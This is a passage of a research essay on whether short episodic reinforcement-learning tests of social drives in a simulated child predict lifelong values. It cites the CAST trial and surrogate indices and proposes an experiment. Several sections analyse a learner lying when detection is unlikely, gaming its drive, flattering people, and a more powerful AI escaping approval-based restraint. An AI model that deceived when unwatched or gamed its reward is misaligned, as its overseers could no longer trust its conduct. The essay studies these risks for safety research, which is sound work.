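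The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a real case of this kind. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had frequent irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden deaths. The trial included only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed them, so every patient had passed the early test. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts one-year survival at 90 per cent with the drugs and 95 per cent without. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the heartbeat count did not measure.

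CAST's result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied it to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Similarly, one drive that passed its early tests and turned out badly would not discredit early tests of every other drive.

Online companies have far more data on how often early and late results disagree, because the largest companies run at least 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction between a short test and a long one. The exceptions tended to involve particular kinds of change, such as changes to content quality. For example, Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a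 random group of users. By most measures these users were more active than others after a month, but after two years they were less active.

Findings about an approval drive may not carry over. Flattery pleases people at once but makes them trust the flatterer less later, so a short test could easily favour a drive that produces flatterers.

### Combining several early measures

A researcher can improve on a single early measure by combining several into a prediction of the late outcome, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) do in *The Surrogate Index*. They first find a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones, using a group of people for whom both are available. They then apply it to a new experiment that has only early results and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

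Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years, and they tried to estimate this effect from only the first 18 months there. The raw effect over those months was 11.7 points, much too high as an estimate of the nine-year average because the benefit faded. They then built an index from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using data from 13,725 people at three other sites to work out the formula. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points.

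For the simulated child, the researcher could raise some children to adulthood and record how often each one helped at six when watched, helped when unwatched, and owned up to breaking things. Suppose the resulting formula for the chance of growing up kind is:

0.20 + 0.05 × (helps when watched) + 0.45 × (helps when unwatched) + 0.20 × (owns up)

Suppose a new drive raises watched helping by 30 percentage points and owning up by 5, but doesn't change unwatched helping. The predicted gain in adult kindness is 0.05 × 30 + 0.20 × 5 = 2.5 points. A researcher who had measured only watched helping would have expected a much larger gain.

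The index requires Prentice's condition to hold for the early measures taken together, and early results to predict late ones in the same way in both groups, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. In their example, a formula is based on informative advertisements, where people who click are often interested in buying. It can't be relied on for clickbait, where clicks don't indicate the same interest. A formula based on children with a sympathy drive could fail in the same way for children with an approval drive, who may help for different reasons.

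*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that an unmeasured influence on both the early and the late results can bias the index. A warm caregiver might make a child helpful at six and kind at 18, and the formula would then overstate how much the early helpfulness contributed to the later kindness. This problem is easier to handle in a simulation, because the researcher can assign caregivers at random and record how warm they are.

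Even a good surrogate index makes mistakes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked one against two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed about 95 per cent of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but always answering "no effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not significant. The two-month results supported 79 per cent of the launches the index recommended, and the index identified 65 per cent of the changes that were worth launching. With drives, approving a bad one could be much worse than missing a third of the good ones, which would waste time.

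### Sorting claims about a drive

The table applies the carry-over criterion to common claims. It assumes usual episodic training, where only the learned weights survive a reset.

| Claim about a drive | Carries over? | Likely error in short episodes | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reward has the wrong sign | Likely | Little | Test single steps with different mixes of feelings |
| It fails to detect people | Likely | False alarms, if the learner has not yet formed the concept | Repeat once the learner can tell people from objects |
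| It produces a certain immediate reaction to a smile or frown | Likely | Little at first, but the reaction may change with age | Repeat from later checkpoints |
| It is better than another specification | Doubtful | Favours drives that please people at once | Compare rankings at several lifespans |
| A certain strength works best | Doubtful | Too strong, if lasting consequences would also restrain the learner | Let companions remember, then tune again |
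| It leads to certain adult values | Unlikely | Averages hide differences between lives | Raise several short-lived children without resets |
| It produces trust and loyalty | Unlikely | Too little loyalty | Let companions remember |
| It restrains the learner from permanent harm | Unlikely | Usually too little restraint, but too much if harm ends the episode and all later reward | Remove the resets and lengthen the horizon |
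| Its effects wear off slowly | Unlikely | Wearing-off goes unnoticed | Repeat one scene hundreds of times in one life |
| The learner will not find a way to game it | Unlikely | The drive looks too safe | Train a copy only to maximise the drive's reward |

The betrayal example shows why the strength setting may not carry over. When resets were frequent, only strong disapproval from the caregiver could prevent the betrayal, but the peer's lasting hostility was enough when resets were rarer. A researcher who tuned the drive in the shorter episodes would therefore make it stronger than a continuous childhood requires, and might produce a child who tells everybody what they want to hear.

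Habituation, the gradual weakening of a reaction through repetition, is hard to see in a short test. If each frown weakens the child's reaction to the next one by 1 per cent, the reaction still has 90 per cent of its original strength after ten frowns, and ordinary variation could easily hide the change. After 500 frowns, it has less than 1 per cent. The effect will build up across episodes if the child stores it in its weights, but not if it depends on short-term memory that each reset clears.

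Whether the child discovers a way to game its drive depends partly on how much experience it gets. If it has a 1-in-50-million chance per step of finding a trick, it has a 2 per cent chance of finding it in a million steps, but it will almost certainly find it in a childhood of 3.8 billion. Episodes can also provide billions of steps in total, so they can reveal any trick that fits inside a single episode. They will miss tricks that take longer than an episode to set up, such as slowly turning two peers against each other so that each prefers the child.

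### When the child becomes more powerful

Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether norm-following depends on the chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, which deters him because he can imagine it happening. An AI that grew more capable could find lies with practically no risk of discovery, so a drive that relied on that risk would stop restraining it. If norm-following does depend on the risk, an approval drive can make agents of similar power cooperate, but not one much stronger than the rest.

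He also argues the other side. He would dislike being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, but disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right, even though it may annoy them. Fear of disapproval would predict the reverse, so he thinks the real motive is pride in being honest. People can also care what a cartoon character would think of them, even though they can't manipulate it into approving of them.

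Pride may need occasional reinforcement from real people. Byrnes observes that people can start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power, although he thinks Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, stayed fairly sane and humble. He tentatively concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

The broken cup from earlier can show what a researcher would have to measure. Owning up brings −0.3, lying brings +0.2, and getting caught brings a further −0.9. If p is the chance of getting caught, and we ignore discounting, lying pays when:

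0.2 − 0.9p > −0.3

Lying is the child's better choice whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below about 0.56. Now suppose that pride lowers the child's reward for each lie by q. The threshold becomes (0.5 − q)/0.9, so if q is more than 0.5, the child does best to own up even when there is no chance of being caught.

A short episode can test the child at any value of p, but it can't show whether q will last. If the child's pride grew out of real approval, and the child is still learning, a long period without getting caught might weaken that pride. To find out, a researcher could start several branches from a checkpoint of an honest child and give the child control of the food and the only key to the house. Its companions would discover every lie in some branches, about one in a hundred in others, and none in the rest. If the child's honesty broke down only after a million steps without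 discovery, a 1,000-step test would not detect the change.

Some branches should also increase the child's power gradually. A child that suddenly receives the key has never practiced using it, while one that gains power over years can learn from small lies that nobody noticed.

The source of the pride may matter as well. Byrnes imagines Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have picked this up from friends he admires, or he may have loved wine first and then come to admire others who love it. For honesty, Byrnes would rather start from an innate motive, such as a dislike of being confused. He worries that a learner that starts from admiring someone will only learn how to look good to that person.

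Two children could score equally well on honesty at six, one because its friends like honesty and the other because it hates confusion. The researcher could tell them apart by replacing their companions, late in life, with ones who enjoy flattery. The first child should then change more than the second.

The child in the house has far less power than the AI that Byrnes is worried about. If the child stops being honest when it gets the key, that is a serious warning about the drive, but even if it stays honest, the drive could still fail in a system with many more options.

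### Who the child cares about

Byrnes also worries about the "moral circle", the set of beings whose feelings matter to the learner. An AI with too narrow a circle might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, while one with too wide a circle might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes thinks people start with innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of moving, which reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria. Between those extremes, what people care about can change. Someone who sees bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes also speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East, where people fed and dressed statues, until a cultural change in the centuries around 1300–800 BC. If he is right, people with the same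 innate detectors came to care about different things in different cultures.

The circle can also shrink because caring is unpleasant. Suppose one peer in the simulated house is often ill and cries a great deal. Each time the child looks away, the unpleasant feeling stops, so looking away becomes a habit. The child then spends less time with the peer and has fewer chances to enjoy its company. A test in the first week might show plenty of sympathy, and a test a year later none. Both would be accurate for the child's age at the time, but neither alone would reveal the trend.

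Short episodes can also mislead in the other direction, by making the drive look too indiscriminate. A new learner may treat a doll as a person because it has a face, and stop only after finding that the doll never reacts to anything, which may take longer than the episode lasts.

To follow the circle over time, the researcher could take checkpoints at several ages and show each one the same characters: the caregiver, a close friend, a stranger, a peer with an unusual face, a doll and a picture of a peer. The researcher would then measure how much the child gives up to relieve each character's apparent distress. In a separate set of lives, the older peer could begin looking after a beetle. If the child starts caring about beetles too, its circle depends on its companions, and the researcher can't predict the circle from the drive alone.

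### The case against episodic benchmarks

Bowling and Elelimy (2025) raise a more general objection to episodic testing in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that four standard foundations of reinforcement learning hinder the study of agents that never stop learning, and propose a replacement for each.

| Usual foundation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state and action, usually with the assumption that agents can return to earlier states | A history process, where what happens next can depend on everything that has happened so far |
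| The goal is a finished product, such as the best policy | The goal is good behaviour in response to experience, with no separate test phase |
| The measure is expected total reward | The measure is hindsight rationality |
| Benchmarks are episodic | Benchmarks have no resets, though few exist so far |

Bowling and Elelimy think that these foundations support each other. For instance, a researcher normally needs many attempts from the same starting point to estimate an expected total, and resets provide them. The real world has no resets, and Bowling and Elelimy point out that their own readers can never return to the state they were in before reading a sentence.

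Hindsight rationality asks whether the learner would have done better by changing its behaviour in some systematic way, given the situations it actually got into. The measure is an average over all steps t in its life:

regret = average of (expected reward from step t with the change − expected reward from step t without it)

Each comparison covers a limited number of future steps. For the change "always own up", for example, the researcher would estimate at every step how much better the child would do by owning up from then on, with its past unchanged. A learner is hindsight rational if its regret approaches zero for every change considered.

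This is a sensible way to measure how well a learner adapts, but it doesn't measure whether a drive is good. If a child betrays all its companions in its first year and then copes well with being alone, its average regret could be tiny, because nearly all the comparisons start after the betrayals. A child that games its drive could also have low regret, since the measure counts the reward the child receives.

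Bowling and Elelimy accept the related objection that regret does not rank agents, because each agent is judged on the particular situations it got into, which differ between agents. They suggest that benchmarks may still need expected reward to rank them.

Running several lives for each drive answers another objection from defenders of episodes, that a single history is hard to generalise from. Resets then happen only between lives, where they do no harm, and the researcher can report both the average outcome and how much the lives differ.

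*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* identifies a subtler problem with comparing whole lives. Researchers often choose settings such as the learning rate by testing them over complete lifetimes and keeping whatever worked best. The learner then benefits from information that an agent with only one life could not have had. Researchers comparing drives should therefore fix these settings in advance or choose them using lives left out of the comparison.

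### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have taken one set of social drives and run it both ways. A first version could use eight drive specifications:

- no social drive
- approval
- sympathy
- approval and sympathy together
- approval and sympathy at double strength
- sympathy only for companions the child can see
- fairness
- sympathy with the friend-or-enemy setting fixed at "enemy"

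The list deliberately includes bad drives. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually stop experiments whose early results look terrible, so they have less evidence on whether bad early results predict bad later ones. A researcher who gave full lives only to promising drives would have the same gap in evidence.

The experiment would test each drive under three kinds of upbringing: the usual episodic training with a reset every 1,000 steps, the same schedule with companions that persist while only the house resets, and a continuous childhood. All three would use the same discount factor, network and total number of steps, and the learners would treat a time limit as an interruption rather than the end of all reward.

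With 64 lives for each combination, the experiment needs 1,536 lives. If each life lasts 10 million steps, 128 copies of the house, each running at 1,000 steps a second, would finish them in about 33 hours, not counting the time the networks need to learn.

The researcher would test every child with the same scenes a third of the way through its life and again near the end. The scenes would include a breakage that nobody could discover, a peer crying in the next room, a profitable but permanent betrayal, the set of characters for measuring the moral circle, and the key to the house. The continuous children would also choose between an old friend and a stranger who behaves identically. Children from the usual episodic training have no old friends, so the researcher would have to predict their loyalty from how they treat companions within an episode.

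An obvious way to compare the results is to rank the eight drives by how their children turn out under each upbringing. If d is the difference between a drive's two ranks, the rank correlation for eight drives is:

1 − (sum of d²)/84

The rank correlation between the two settings is 1 if they rank the eight drives identically, and chance alone would put it above 0.74 or below −0.74 only about one time in 20. But it can be positive even when the episodes lead to the most important mistake, which is choosing a bad drive. If the drive that ranks first in the episodes ranks last in the continuous lives and the other seven keep their order, the correlation is still 0.33. The researcher should therefore also report how much worse the children turn out with the drive that ranked first in the episodes than with the drive that is best in continuous lives.

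The researcher can use the early tests in the continuous lives to check Prentice's condition directly, by testing whether knowing the drive still improves the prediction of how children turn out among those with the same early scores. The researcher could also build a surrogate index from seven of the drives, use it to predict outcomes for the eighth, and repeat this for each drive in turn. That would test whether the index works for a drive left out when building it, which is how researchers would want to use it.

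Both sides should say in advance which results would show that episodes are an adequate substitute. I suggest two criteria: the best drive in the episodes is among the top two in the continuous lives, and the late scores from the two upbringings are close for every drive. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that the scores are close. With 64 lives in each group, the margin of error is about 0.35 standard deviations either way, so the observed gap must be smaller than about 0.15 to rule out a true gap of half a standard deviation.

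Supporters of continuous childhoods would be right if the drive that won in episodic training finished in the bottom half after a continuous childhood, or if drives with equal early scores produced clearly different adults. They would be only partly right if children with lasting companions turned out like those raised continuously, because researchers could then keep resetting the house as long as everyone in it kept their memories.

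Episodic and continuous training could give closely matching results at 10 million steps and still diverge in a longer life. To test this, the researcher could repeat the comparison for two of the drives with lives of 100 million steps, which take about 28 hours each. If the gap between the two upbringings grew with the length of the life, even a close match in the shorter lives would be a poor guide to a full childhood.
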